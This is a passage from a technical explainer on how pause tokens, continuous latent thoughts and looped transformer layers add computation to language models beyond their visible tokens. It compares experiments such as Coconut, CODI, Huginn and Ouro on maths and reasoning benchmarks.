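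The model rarely used the pauses after "didn", where the rest of the word is obvious, but often used them after plural nouns such as "players". Skipping pauses saved no computation, because the software processed all three even when the model didn't use them. The gains therefore required processing four times as many positions. On GSM8K the model also wrote out its reasoning, and counting only the words of that reasoning would miss three quarters of the positions.

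### Extra computation or better training?

Blank tokens also change how a model learns, so better scores don't necessarily mean it computes anything useful at those tokens. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that this effect has received too little attention. Normally, the hidden state at the end of a reasoning step has to predict the first word of the next step. If a blank token comes between them, training puts less direct pressure on that hidden state. Kim and colleagues propose that the model then overwrites less of what it already knew, and that the hidden state can hold more information for later steps.

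The first test used a small transformer that learned one set of number sequences and then another. Models trained with and without pauses learned the second set equally well, but the loss on the first set rose to about 6 without pauses and only about 1.5 with them.

They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths or code. With Qwen3-1.7B, they varied the position of the pauses while keeping their number the same. Compared with fine-tuning without pauses, placing them after the question lowered the maths average by 0.9 points and raised the code average by 1.4. Placing them between reasoning steps or lines of code raised both averages by about 2.5 points. However, most of the maths gain comes from AMC23, a 40-question test on which accuracy rose from 27.5 to 37.5 per cent, a difference of four questions.

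The comparison of placements doesn't settle the matter, because a pause between steps also gives the model extra computation at a different moment. Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment is more informative, because the models wrote their practice answers without pauses, and pauses appeared only in the calculation that updated the parameters. Average accuracy still rose by 1.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.4 for one with 4 billion. These gains are small, but extra computation while writing the practice answers can't explain them.

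Goyal and colleagues found contrary evidence when they fine-tuned and tested their pause-pretrained model without pauses. It clearly beat the standard model on only two tasks, so most of the gains in their experiment seem to have needed pauses when the model answered. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size may depend on when in training the pauses appear.

### Extra positions at larger scale

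The largest experiments give the model extra copies of each token instead of identical pause tokens. *Efficient Pretraining Length Scaling* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, feeding in each token two or three times and using only the last copy to predict the next token. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 54.7 per cent with one copy to 56.2 with two and 56.7 with three.

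Generating text with $K$ copies takes about $K$ times as much arithmetic, but not $K$ times as long. When a model serves one user at a time, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and can process the copies in parallel while it waits. Wu and colleagues found that even 256 copies slowed a smaller model's generation by at most 20 per cent. Most of the extra computation would therefore not show up in either the visible tokens or the response time.

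The WeChat AI Team (2026), in *Hidden Decoding at Scale*, applied a similar method to mixture-of-experts models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters, of which 3 billion and 23 billion are active for any one token. They continued training pretrained models with four positions for each token. Each position has its own table of starting vectors, so the same token starts as a different vector at each one. As with pauses, the model has no training target at the first three positions.

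On all nine benchmarks in the comparison, both models scored higher than versions trained without the extra positions. The larger model's score rose from 89.1 to 91.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 49.0 to 51.0 per cent on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. But each training batch took 4.4 times as much computation for the larger model and 5.1 times as much for the smaller one. Because the versions were trained on the same data but with different amounts of computation, the comparison doesn't show whether the extra positions were the best use of the added computation.

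The extra positions add width but no serial depth, because the model processes all four positions in the same forward pass. They also never appear in the text, so when one of these models writes 1,000 tokens, it has processed 4,000 positions. Applying the $2N$ rule to the written tokens would miss most of the arithmetic.

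## Training models to reason in vectors instead of words

Written reasoning adds serial depth, which extra positions alone do not, but each intermediate result has to fit into a token. Continuous thoughts, the hidden states fed back as input in the superposition proof, also add serial depth but are not converted to tokens.

*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of such methods, gives several reasons for moving away from text. Much of the text serves grammar and coherence, a token can lose fine detail that the hidden state contained, and the model has to write tokens one after another. Continuous thoughts may help with the first two problems, but each thought still depends on the one before it, so they save time only if a few of them can replace many tokens.

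### From hidden state to next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the continuous reasoning.
2. The top layer produces a hidden state at the marker. Normally the software would use it to choose a token and then look up that token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the first layer. Coconut skips both steps and uses the hidden state itself as the next input.
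3. The model runs again, and the new hidden state becomes the input after that. This repeats for a fixed number of thoughts.
4. The software inserts an end marker, and the model goes back to writing ordinary text. It can attend to the thoughts as it would to any earlier position.

If $e(x)$ is the embedding of token $x$, the start marker is at position $i$, and $F$ stands for all the model's layers, the hidden state at a later position $t$ is

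$$h_t = F\big(e(x_1), \dots, e(x_i),\, h_i,\, h_{i+1}, \dots, h_{t-1}\big)$$

In an ordinary chain of thought, every entry in the brackets would be the embedding of a token. A continuous thought feeds the entire top-layer result into the next forward pass, which a filler dot does not do.

Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when the model should stop thinking, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they used that.

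### Coconut's staged training

Nobody knows what the right vectors are, so a model can't learn them by copying examples. Hao and colleagues start from written reasoning and replace it with vectors in stages. One of their training problems asks how much John pays in a year to have his grass cut. The grass grows half an inch a month, he cuts it to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4, and each cut costs $100. The written chain has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300.

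At first, the model learns to write all four steps. In the next stage, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, and the model writes the other three. Two more stages replace the second and third steps in the same way. The last stage keeps the six thoughts but removes the fourth step, so the model has to go directly from the vectors to 300.

Training scores the model only on its predictions of the text that comes after the latent thoughts. A thought doesn't have to encode the reasoning step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

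Hao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they made. A ProsQA puzzle lists invented facts such as "every shumpus is a rempus" and asks, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. To answer, the model has to find a route through a network of about 23 concepts with 36 connections.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy (tokens) | ProsQA accuracy (tokens) |
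|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut, six thoughts | 34.1% (8.2) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 95.5% (8.2) |

On GSM8K, Coconut was twice as accurate as the answer-only model but scored almost nine points below written reasoning. On ProsQA, Coconut did much better than written reasoning, which often followed a wrong branch or invented a connection. On ProntoQA, an easier logic test, Coconut scored 99.8 per cent and written reasoning 98.8 per cent, though Coconut used a tenth of the tokens.

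The last two rows of the table suggest that most of the gain on ProsQA came from the staged training, because models that went through the same stages without continuous thoughts scored almost as high. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the gain to a vector's ability to keep several branches open, as in the superposition proof. GSM8K provides better evidence that the vectors help, because Coconut beat pause tokens there by ten points after the same stages. Coconut also needed the stages, since a model that started directly with six thoughts scored only 14.4 per cent on GSM8K, slightly below the answer-only model.

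### CODI: a model that teaches itself

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) suspected that Coconut falls short on GSM8K because the model forgets some of what it learned in earlier training stages. *CODI* instead uses a single stage, in which the same model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it is given the question and a correct written chain, and learns to write out the chain and the answer. As the student, it gets only the question and produces six continuous thoughts before answering.

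In both roles, the answer comes after the words "The answer is:". By the time the teacher reaches the colon, its hidden states reflect what it has read in the chain. Training pushes the student's hidden states at the same colon towards the teacher's, in all $M$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| h^{l}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{l}_{\text{student}} \right|$$

Training reduces this difference by adjusting only the student's side. To match the teacher, the student has to get the same information from its six vectors as the teacher gets from the text. The full training loss adds this difference to the usual prediction losses for both roles.

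With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7 per cent on GSM8K, almost matching the 44.1 per cent achieved with written reasoning. Without the alignment term, it scored 24.5 per cent. The researchers also had to leave the last step out of the teacher's chain. When they kept it, accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent, probably because the teacher could copy the answer from that step instead of working it out, which left little for the student to learn from the teacher's hidden states.

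Written reasoning also scored higher than CODI in a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, at 61.6 per cent against 55.6. The written chains in this training data contain only equations and average about 25 tokens. When the chains also explained the steps in English and averaged 62 to 69 tokens, CODI scored half a point higher than written reasoning with GPT-2 and four points lower with Llama. CODI used six thoughts in every case.

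These scores don't show what the six vectors contain. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* examines this question in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters.

### What six thoughts cost

Each continuous thought takes a forward pass, just as a written token does. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, so if it answers immediately, the serial depth up to the first token of the answer is 12. Six thoughts add six more passes, each of which starts from the top-layer result of the previous one. The depth becomes

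$$12 + 6 \times 12 = 84 \text{ layers.}$$

Six pause tokens would leave the depth at 12, and a written chain of 25 tokens could raise it by up to 300. Six latent thoughts therefore add much more depth than pause tokens do, but less than the written chain they replace.

Coconut's reasoning vectors don't appear in the text it writes. Its count of 8.2 tokens on GSM8K seems to include the six vectors, because the answer-only model generates exactly six fewer tokens. If so, a reader would see about 2.2 tokens from either model. Hao and colleagues measured 0.09 seconds per question for Coconut and 0.03 for the answer-only model, so Coconut took three times as long to write about the same amount of text.

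Counting only visible tokens also overstates the savings over written reasoning. That count falls by 91 per cent, from 25.0 to 2.2, but the reduction is 67 per cent if the six vectors are included. The measured time fell by a similar 65 per cent, from 0.26 seconds.

### Why larger models had trouble

Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on two larger Llama models, this time with one thought per written step. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 26.0 per cent when answering directly and 31.7 per cent with Coconut. The 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 42.2 to 43.6 per cent. Hao and colleagues suggest that switching to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language.

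A more serious problem is that Coconut can do worse with a larger model. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) tested Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and three other sets of maths word problems. With 3 billion parameters, Coconut averaged 50.3 per cent, about the same as written reasoning. With 8 billion, it averaged 41.5 per cent, 20 points below written reasoning.

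They trace this to a mismatch between hidden states and embeddings. The first layer was trained to take embeddings as input, while the top layer's hidden states are used to predict the next token. The two smaller Llama models use the same table of vectors for their embeddings and for the output step, which probably keeps their hidden states and embeddings fairly similar. The 8-billion-parameter model has a separate table for each, so its hidden states can be very different from the embeddings its first layer was trained on.

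The mismatch occurs alongside what researchers call feature collapse. Liu and colleagues compared the thoughts that the 8-billion-parameter model produced for 20 different questions. With Coconut, the vectors were nearly identical after two steps. A vector that is the same for every question is no better as an input than a pause token, and may be worse. In a version of Liu and colleagues' own method that used raw hidden states, the same model averaged 45.3 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent when pause tokens replaced the thoughts.

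Their solution is to mix each hidden state with embeddings. The model first computes its probabilities $P(w)$ for the next token, as if it were about to write one. The next input is then

$$z = \alpha h + (1 - \alpha) \sum_{w} P(w)\, e(w)$$

If the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.7 and "twelve" 0.3, the sum is 0.7 times the embedding of "ten" plus 0.3 times that of "twelve". This sum resembles the first layer's usual inputs more closely than the hidden state $h$ does, but $h$ retains more of the context. $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

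| Average accuracy on four benchmarks | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 29.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Coconut | 25.2% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| Embedding mixture only | 26.4% | 44.5% | 66.0% |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4% | 52.4% | 68.8% |

Adding an adapter layer raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 70.3 per cent. The method in the third row uses only the sum in the formula and needs no special training. It already beat written reasoning on the 8-billion-parameter model, so at that size the embeddings contributed more to the gain than the hidden state did.

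Unlike Coconut, this method keeps the written chain of thought and inserts continuous thoughts where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain. The 8-billion-parameter model used more of them on harder questions, so counting only its words would miss computation that increases with difficulty.

### Letting the number of thoughts vary

Coconut and CODI use six thoughts whether a problem has one step or five. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, let the model decide after each thought whether to continue. They also add some randomness, so the same question can lead to different sequences of thoughts, which makes it possible to sample several and compare them. A sequence of $T$ thoughts earns the reward

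$$R = V e^{-\lambda T}$$

where $V$ measures the quality of the answer and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each extra thought. Most reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest reward. Here, the model learns to produce each sequence in proportion to its reward, so several good ways of reaching an answer can survive.

Zou and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, other maths word problems and a test of data understanding, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They report that it had 9.5 per cent better accuracy and 27.2 per cent shorter reasoning than two earlier latent methods, CoLaR and ReGuLaR.

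These gains are relative, and most of the improvement is over CoLaR, the weaker of the two. On the three benchmarks used for fine-tuning, Latent Thought Flow averaged 66.9 per cent across the four models, compared with 63.3 per cent for ReGuLaR. The average number of thoughts fell only from 2.06 to 1.92.

The comparison with written reasoning is less reliable. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.1 per cent on GSM8K with continuous thoughts and 19.2 per cent with a written chain of about 121 tokens, but Liu and colleagues got 49.5 per cent from written reasoning with a model of the same size. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-parameter version of CODI scored 13.3 per cent, far below the 55.6 per cent that Shen and colleagues reported. Zou and colleagues gave every method the same training budget, which may have been too small for some of them.

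With a single latent thought, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems. This was higher than the other latent methods in the comparison, but the low score suggests that very short latent reasoning solves few hard problems.

### Keeping the numbers in writing

*Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compresses only part of the written chain of thought. A small add-on decoder drafts the next few tokens and estimates how reliable each one is. A second component turns the reliable tokens at the start of the draft into one vector, which the main model takes as input in place of those tokens. If no part of the draft is reliable enough, the model writes the next token as usual.

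On GSM8K and three related maths benchmarks, this shortened the written reasoning of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 58.4 per cent and lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points. The effect on accuracy depends on which words are compressed. On GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 54.7 per cent with a full written chain. Compressing arbitrary stretches of the chain reduced its score to 17.3 per cent, while keeping all the numbers in writing and compressing only other words reduced it to 51.8. Vectors seem to replace connecting phrases well but store exact numbers poorly.

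The 58.4 per cent refers only to written tokens. The decoder still drafts the words the model doesn't write, and each compressed vector still goes through the main model, so computation probably falls by less than the length of the text does.

### Ten vectors in place of a long opening

Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, replace just the beginning of the reasoning. Their model takes a fixed number of latent steps, often 10 or 20, and then continues in text. To keep its inputs close to embeddings, it doesn't feed back the hidden state itself. An extra layer $g$ uses the hidden state to predict how far to move from the previous input:

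$$\hat{e}_i = \hat{e}_{i-1} + g(h_{i-1})$$

During training, $g$ learns from the differences between the embeddings of consecutive words in a written chain.

The main tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the larger model's correct answers took a median of about 2,000 tokens with written reasoning and about 350 with 10 or 20 latent steps, including the latent steps. The median time for all answers, right or wrong, fell from 45.7 to 8.6 seconds with 10 latent steps.

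When Kumar and colleagues stopped both models after 512 steps, the one with 10 latent steps had solved over 40 per cent of the problems and the one with written reasoning had solved almost none. With a limit of 4,096 steps, the model with written reasoning caught up and often did better. With latent steps, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 also gave shorter answers and had the same advantage under tight limits.

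Surprisingly, 10 vectors can shorten the text by more than 1,600 tokens. Kumar and colleagues believe that the vectors carry the early part of the reasoning, and in some examples the text does begin in the middle of a solution, with quantities from the problem. The vectors may also make the model write more tersely. On GSM8K, the same trained model wrote about 1,000 tokens with no latent steps and fewer than 200 with five or ten.

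By the last latent step, the vectors were almost at right angles to the embeddings of the words at the corresponding point in a written chain. Accuracy fell when the model took 80 or 100 latent steps, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to small errors that build up from step to step.

### Training cost and scale

None of these experiments used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were school-level maths. Researchers have applied pause-like methods to models with up to 617 billion parameters.

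Training time is probably one reason for this difference. When a model learns from a written chain, all the words are available from the start, so it can process them in a single pass. Continuous thoughts don't exist until the model computes them, so Coconut needs $n + 1$ passes in sequence to train with $n$ thoughts. The KV cache avoids repeating work, but each pass still has to wait for the previous one. This is manageable with six thoughts, but with 1,000, every training example would take 1,001 passes.

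Long sequences of thoughts may also be harder to learn. Shen and colleagues point out that CODI's first thought gets its training signal from an answer at least six steps later, and that adding more thoughts would increase this distance.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the wait by building all their training vectors from a known written chain, which takes two passes however long the chain is. In training, each vector therefore starts from the correct embedding of the previous word. When the model answers a real question, each vector starts from the model's own previous vector instead, so an error in one step carries over into the next.

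## Models that repeat their layers instead of writing more

Looped models run some of their layers several times in each forward pass, which adds serial depth without adding tokens. They also avoid the training problem that has kept continuous-thought methods at a small scale, because they can learn from ordinary text and process a whole passage at once.

### How a looped model works

Most designs divide the layers into three groups. The opening layers run once and turn the text into vectors. The middle layers form a block that runs $r$ times, and each run starts from the output of the previous one. The closing layers run once and turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

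Take a model with four layers, of which the middle two form the block. If the block runs three times, each token passes through

$$1 + 2 \times 3 + 1 = 8 \text{ layers.}$$

A model that runs its four layers twice per token does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary eight-layer model of the same width, and has the same serial depth per forward pass, but stores the parameters of only four layers. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the serial depth can reach 8,000 layers, compared with 4,000 if it ran them once per token.

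The $2N$ rule therefore needs a correction. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, separate the parameters that run once, $N_{\text{once}}$, from those in the block, $N_{\text{rec}}$, and put the operations per token at

$$2\,(N_{\text{once}} + r N_{\text{rec}})$$

In the four-layer example, applying $2N$ to the stored parameters would miss half of the arithmetic.

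Designs differ in what the block receives. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, give it the opening layers' output $e$ again in every loop, along with its own previous result:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, r$$

The first state, $s_0$, is random noise, which encourages the model to reach the same result from any starting point. Other designs supply the text only once, so later loops receive only the output of earlier ones.

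### Loops and continuous thoughts

Looping adds computation at existing positions, whereas a continuous thought adds a new position that later ones can attend to. When the loops finish, the model outputs a token, and the next forward pass starts from that token's embedding. If a calculation needs more depth than the loops provide, the model still has to write down an intermediate result.

Looped models are simpler to train than Coconut because all the positions of a known text can go through the first loop together, then the second, and so on. With 32 loops, the block of layers runs 32 times whether the text has 100 tokens or 4,000.

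The two methods can overlap, though. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the previous token's final state instead of noise, which saved one or two loops on average. Hidden states then pass directly from one position to the next, much as they do in Coconut.

### Huginn

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers, so 32 loops give a depth of $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. The block holds about 1.5 billion parameters, and the opening and closing layers together hold about as many. At 32 loops, the model therefore uses about as much computation as an ordinary model with $1.5 + 32 \times 1.5 = 49.5$ billion parameters. This matches the paper's claim that performance improved up to a computation load equivalent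 to 50 billion parameters.

The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of 32, so that the finished model would work with different numbers. The effect of adding loops depended on the task:

| Accuracy by number of loops | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1% | 84.8% | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 24.1% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 34.4% | 38.2% |
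| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 49.4% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 29.3% | 36.1% | 45.1% | 48.7% | 65.2% |

The model's score on SciQ stopped improving after 16 loops, while its score on ARC-Challenge was still rising at 32. On GSM8K, it solved none of the problems with one loop and 34.8 per cent with 32. The HellaSwag row is puzzling because Geiping and colleagues say eight loops were nearly enough for that task. The row's numbers may come from two different scoring methods.

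Additional loops also helped more when the prompt contained more worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, but kept rising until about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

Geiping and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical model that ran the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this single-pass model scored 1.8 per cent on GSM8K and Huginn scored 9.0. They say that looping helped most on harder tasks, but the gain was only 2 points on ARC-Challenge, compared with 7 on SciQ. Huginn also did about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as the single-pass model, so the comparison shows what looping adds to a fixed set of parameters, but not whether looping is the best use of computation. Despite the extra arithmetic, Huginn performed roughly like the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, probably partly because it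 had seen relatively little training text.

Huginn's GSM8K scores also depended on written reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told the model to give only the final answer. Its accuracy rose from 3.1 per cent with 4 loops to 4.9 per cent with 32, and was no higher with 256. With a written chain of thought, it scored 24.9 per cent under the same strict scoring. It also needed the loops, since it scored zero when it wrote out its steps with only one loop. The loops seem to have made each written step more reliable without replacing them.

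### Ouro and a learned exit

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a family of models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as were used to train Huginn. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both run their entire stack of layers four times by default, for effective depths of 96 and 192 layers. The researchers started with eight loops but cut the number to four when training became unstable.

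Ouro can also stop early. After loop $t$, a small component called the exit gate gives a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop $n$ is

$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \lambda_t)$$

and the model stops once this passes a threshold that the user sets. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops, and a threshold of 0.8 after three.

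Zhu and colleagues train the gate in two stages. During pretraining, the model makes a prediction after every loop, and the training loss weights each prediction's error by the probability of stopping there. Later loops usually predict better, so they gain weight, get more training and improve further. With nothing else in the loss, the gate would eventually always stop at the last loop, so they add a term that rewards spreading the probability over several loops. In the second stage, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only when another loop reduces the prediction error by more than a small threshold.

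On MMLU, the smaller model scored 41 per cent with one loop, 60 with two, 67 with three and slightly more with four. With the trained gate, it scored about 66 per cent using an average of 2.5 loops. Two tokens in the same answer can therefore take different amounts of computation, though each adds one to the token count.

The researchers compared Ouro with larger ordinary models from the Qwen3 family:

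| Base models | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% |

After further training on written reasoning, the larger Ouro model scored slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems (76.4 per cent against 75.3), but much lower on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition (50.3 against 66.7).

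Zhu and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency. This saves memory for the parameters, but not computation. Four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion, and the larger Ouro model takes about as much as one pass through 10 billion. Both Ouro models do more arithmetic per token than the Qwen3 models beside them in the table. The training data also differed, so we can't tell from the table how much of the result comes from looping.

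Smaller experiments in the same paper isolate the effect of looping better. Models that memorised invented biographies stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops, but looping helped models combine what they had learned. On nested arithmetic with 24 operations and no written steps, a three-layer model scored 11.0 per cent when its layers ran once and 92.2 per cent when they ran four times. A model with twelve separate layers, which does the same amount of computation as the four loops, scored 34.8 per cent. These results fit the proofs that looping extends the range of problems a model can solve without writing, although the looped model also beat an ordinary model of equal depth, probably because the task applies the same rules repeatedly.

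### What a loop is worth beside a layer

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much each loop helps with general text prediction. Every model was 20 layers deep, but the number of layers that shared parameters varied. The ordinary version had 20 separate layers. A version with four loops had two opening layers, a block of four layers that ran four times, and two closing layers. All the versions did about the same arithmetic per token, but the looped ones had fewer parameters.

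From 116 training runs, they fitted a formula for the prediction loss in which a looped model counts as having

$$N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}}$$

parameters. If $\varphi$ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new layers, and if it were 0, the repeats would be worthless. The fit gave 0.46. Four loops are therefore worth $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ separate copies of the block, though they cost as much computation as four. In one of their examples, a 410-million-parameter model with four loops predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but costs as much to train as one with 1 billion.

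The value of $\varphi$ depends on how the model is built and trained. Carrying two parallel streams of information between loops raised it to 0.65. Backpropagating through only the later loops, a common way to save computation during training that Huginn also used, lowered it to 0.38.

Prediction loss depends a lot on factual knowledge, which loops don't store. Loops could still help more with reasoning, as in Ouro's arithmetic task. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths word problems, but their models were too small to settle the question.

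### Adding loops to an existing model

Developers can convert a trained model into a looped one instead of training one from scratch. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three open models with about 1 billion parameters each. This is possible because every layer in a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives, so different layers work with similar kinds of vectors. A group of layers can therefore learn to take its own output as input.

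The researchers kept the first four of TinyLlama's 22 layers as opening layers and the last four as closing layers. They used the eight layers before the closing layers as the repeated block and discarded the other six. Removing layers damages a model's general language ability, so they trained the model on ordinary text before training it on maths. They also raised the average number of loops gradually, which reduced the computation needed for training.

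When the converted and original models were trained further with the same amount of computation, the converted models could score higher on maths despite having fewer parameters. This result is more favourable to loops than the scaling result, but it accounts only for training computation. If TinyLlama's block runs eight times, each token passes through $4 + 8 \times 8 + 4 = 72$ layers instead of 22, so every token takes more computation when the model is used.

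### More loops than in training

Because the same block can run any number of times, a user could give a hard question more loops than the model had in training. Doing this with Ouro makes its answers worse. The reasoning-tuned 2.6-billion-parameter model scored 76.4 per cent on OlympiadBench with four loops and 39.3 per cent with eight. On the 2024 AIME, its score had already fallen from 70.3 per cent with three loops to 64.7 per cent with four. The extra loops add computation and serial depth, so neither quantity reliably measures useful work here.

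In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in small models that learned to add four-digit numbers. In many transformers, each layer adds an update to a running vector without rescaling the total. Over many loops, the vector grows until later computation breaks down. Rescaling after each update keeps the vector within bounds, but the models then tended to settle into states that gave wrong answers.

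Their method varies the number of loops during training and penalises the block when small differences between states grow from one loop to the next. If these differences shrink instead, further loops bring the state closer to a fixed point, where another loop changes nothing. By the eighth loop, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro's score on GSM8K had fallen 20.5 per cent from its peak. The score of the version trained with this method also fell from its peak, but by 8.3 per cent.

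### Time, memory and the case for looping once

Each loop can start only after the previous one finishes, so four loops take about four times as long as one. In a standard implementation, Ouro also stores separate keys and values for every loop, which makes its KV cache four times as large.

Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needs all four sets of cached keys and values while it processes the prompt, but can keep only the last loop's set for the text it generates. With only the last set, GSM8K accuracy hardly changed and MATH500 accuracy fell by 2 points. Keeping only the first loop's set reduced GSM8K accuracy from 78.9 to 18.7 per cent.

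This shortcut can also increase serial depth. When the cache holds only fourth-loop results, the first loop at a new position reads those results from earlier positions. Late results can then reach early layers without passing through a written token, which can't happen in an ordinary transformer. The chain of unwritten steps can therefore grow with the length of the text.

*LoopCoder-v2* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a design that avoids most of the waiting. The second loop at each position receives the current token's embedding plus the first-loop result from the *previous* position. That result is already available, so the processor can run both loops at once. Later loops share the first loop's cache and add only a short window of recent tokens. With two loops, the model does about twice the arithmetic with little change in token count or response time.

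They trained four coding models with 7 billion parameters each, using one to four loops. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real software bugs, and the average covers ten coding and tool-use benchmarks:

| Loops | SWE-bench Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 34.3% |

Each of these models used the number of loops it had trained with, unlike Ouro in the tests beyond four loops. The researchers recommend one extra pass. They attribute the decline to the shift between positions. At each extra loop, a token receives information meant for its neighbour, which harms the model's predictions by about the same amount every time. The second loop improves predictions enough to outweigh this harm, but the third and fourth improve them too little.

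This argument applies only to one design, since ordinary loops don't involve the shift. Ouro's base models improved up to four loops, and Huginn improved up to 32 on some tasks. Written reasoning also still helped the two-loop LoopCoder-v2. A version trained to write out its reasoning scored 62.3 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 35.4 per cent for the version without it.

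### What happens from loop to loop

If the loops worked like a hidden chain of thought, a model solving 2 × 3 + 1 might reach 6 in an early loop and 7 in a later one. Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in Huginn with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the output layer to see which tokens score highest. They also tried a version that first passes the state through the model's final layers.

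On 67 problems that Huginn solved correctly, the intermediate and final numbers both became likely within the first few loops, and the intermediate number didn't come first. The results also depended on which version of the lens was used. For the same hidden state after the block's last layer, the ordinary lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the other version gave digits. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden reasoning that these methods miss. Huginn also solved only 19 per cent of the full problem set, so there may have been little multi-step reasoning to find.

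*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) suggests that looped models repeatedly refine their hidden states. It found that these states often settle into a cycle, with each layer of the repeated block returning to nearly the same state on every loop. Each loop also goes through processing stages similar to those of a complete ordinary model.

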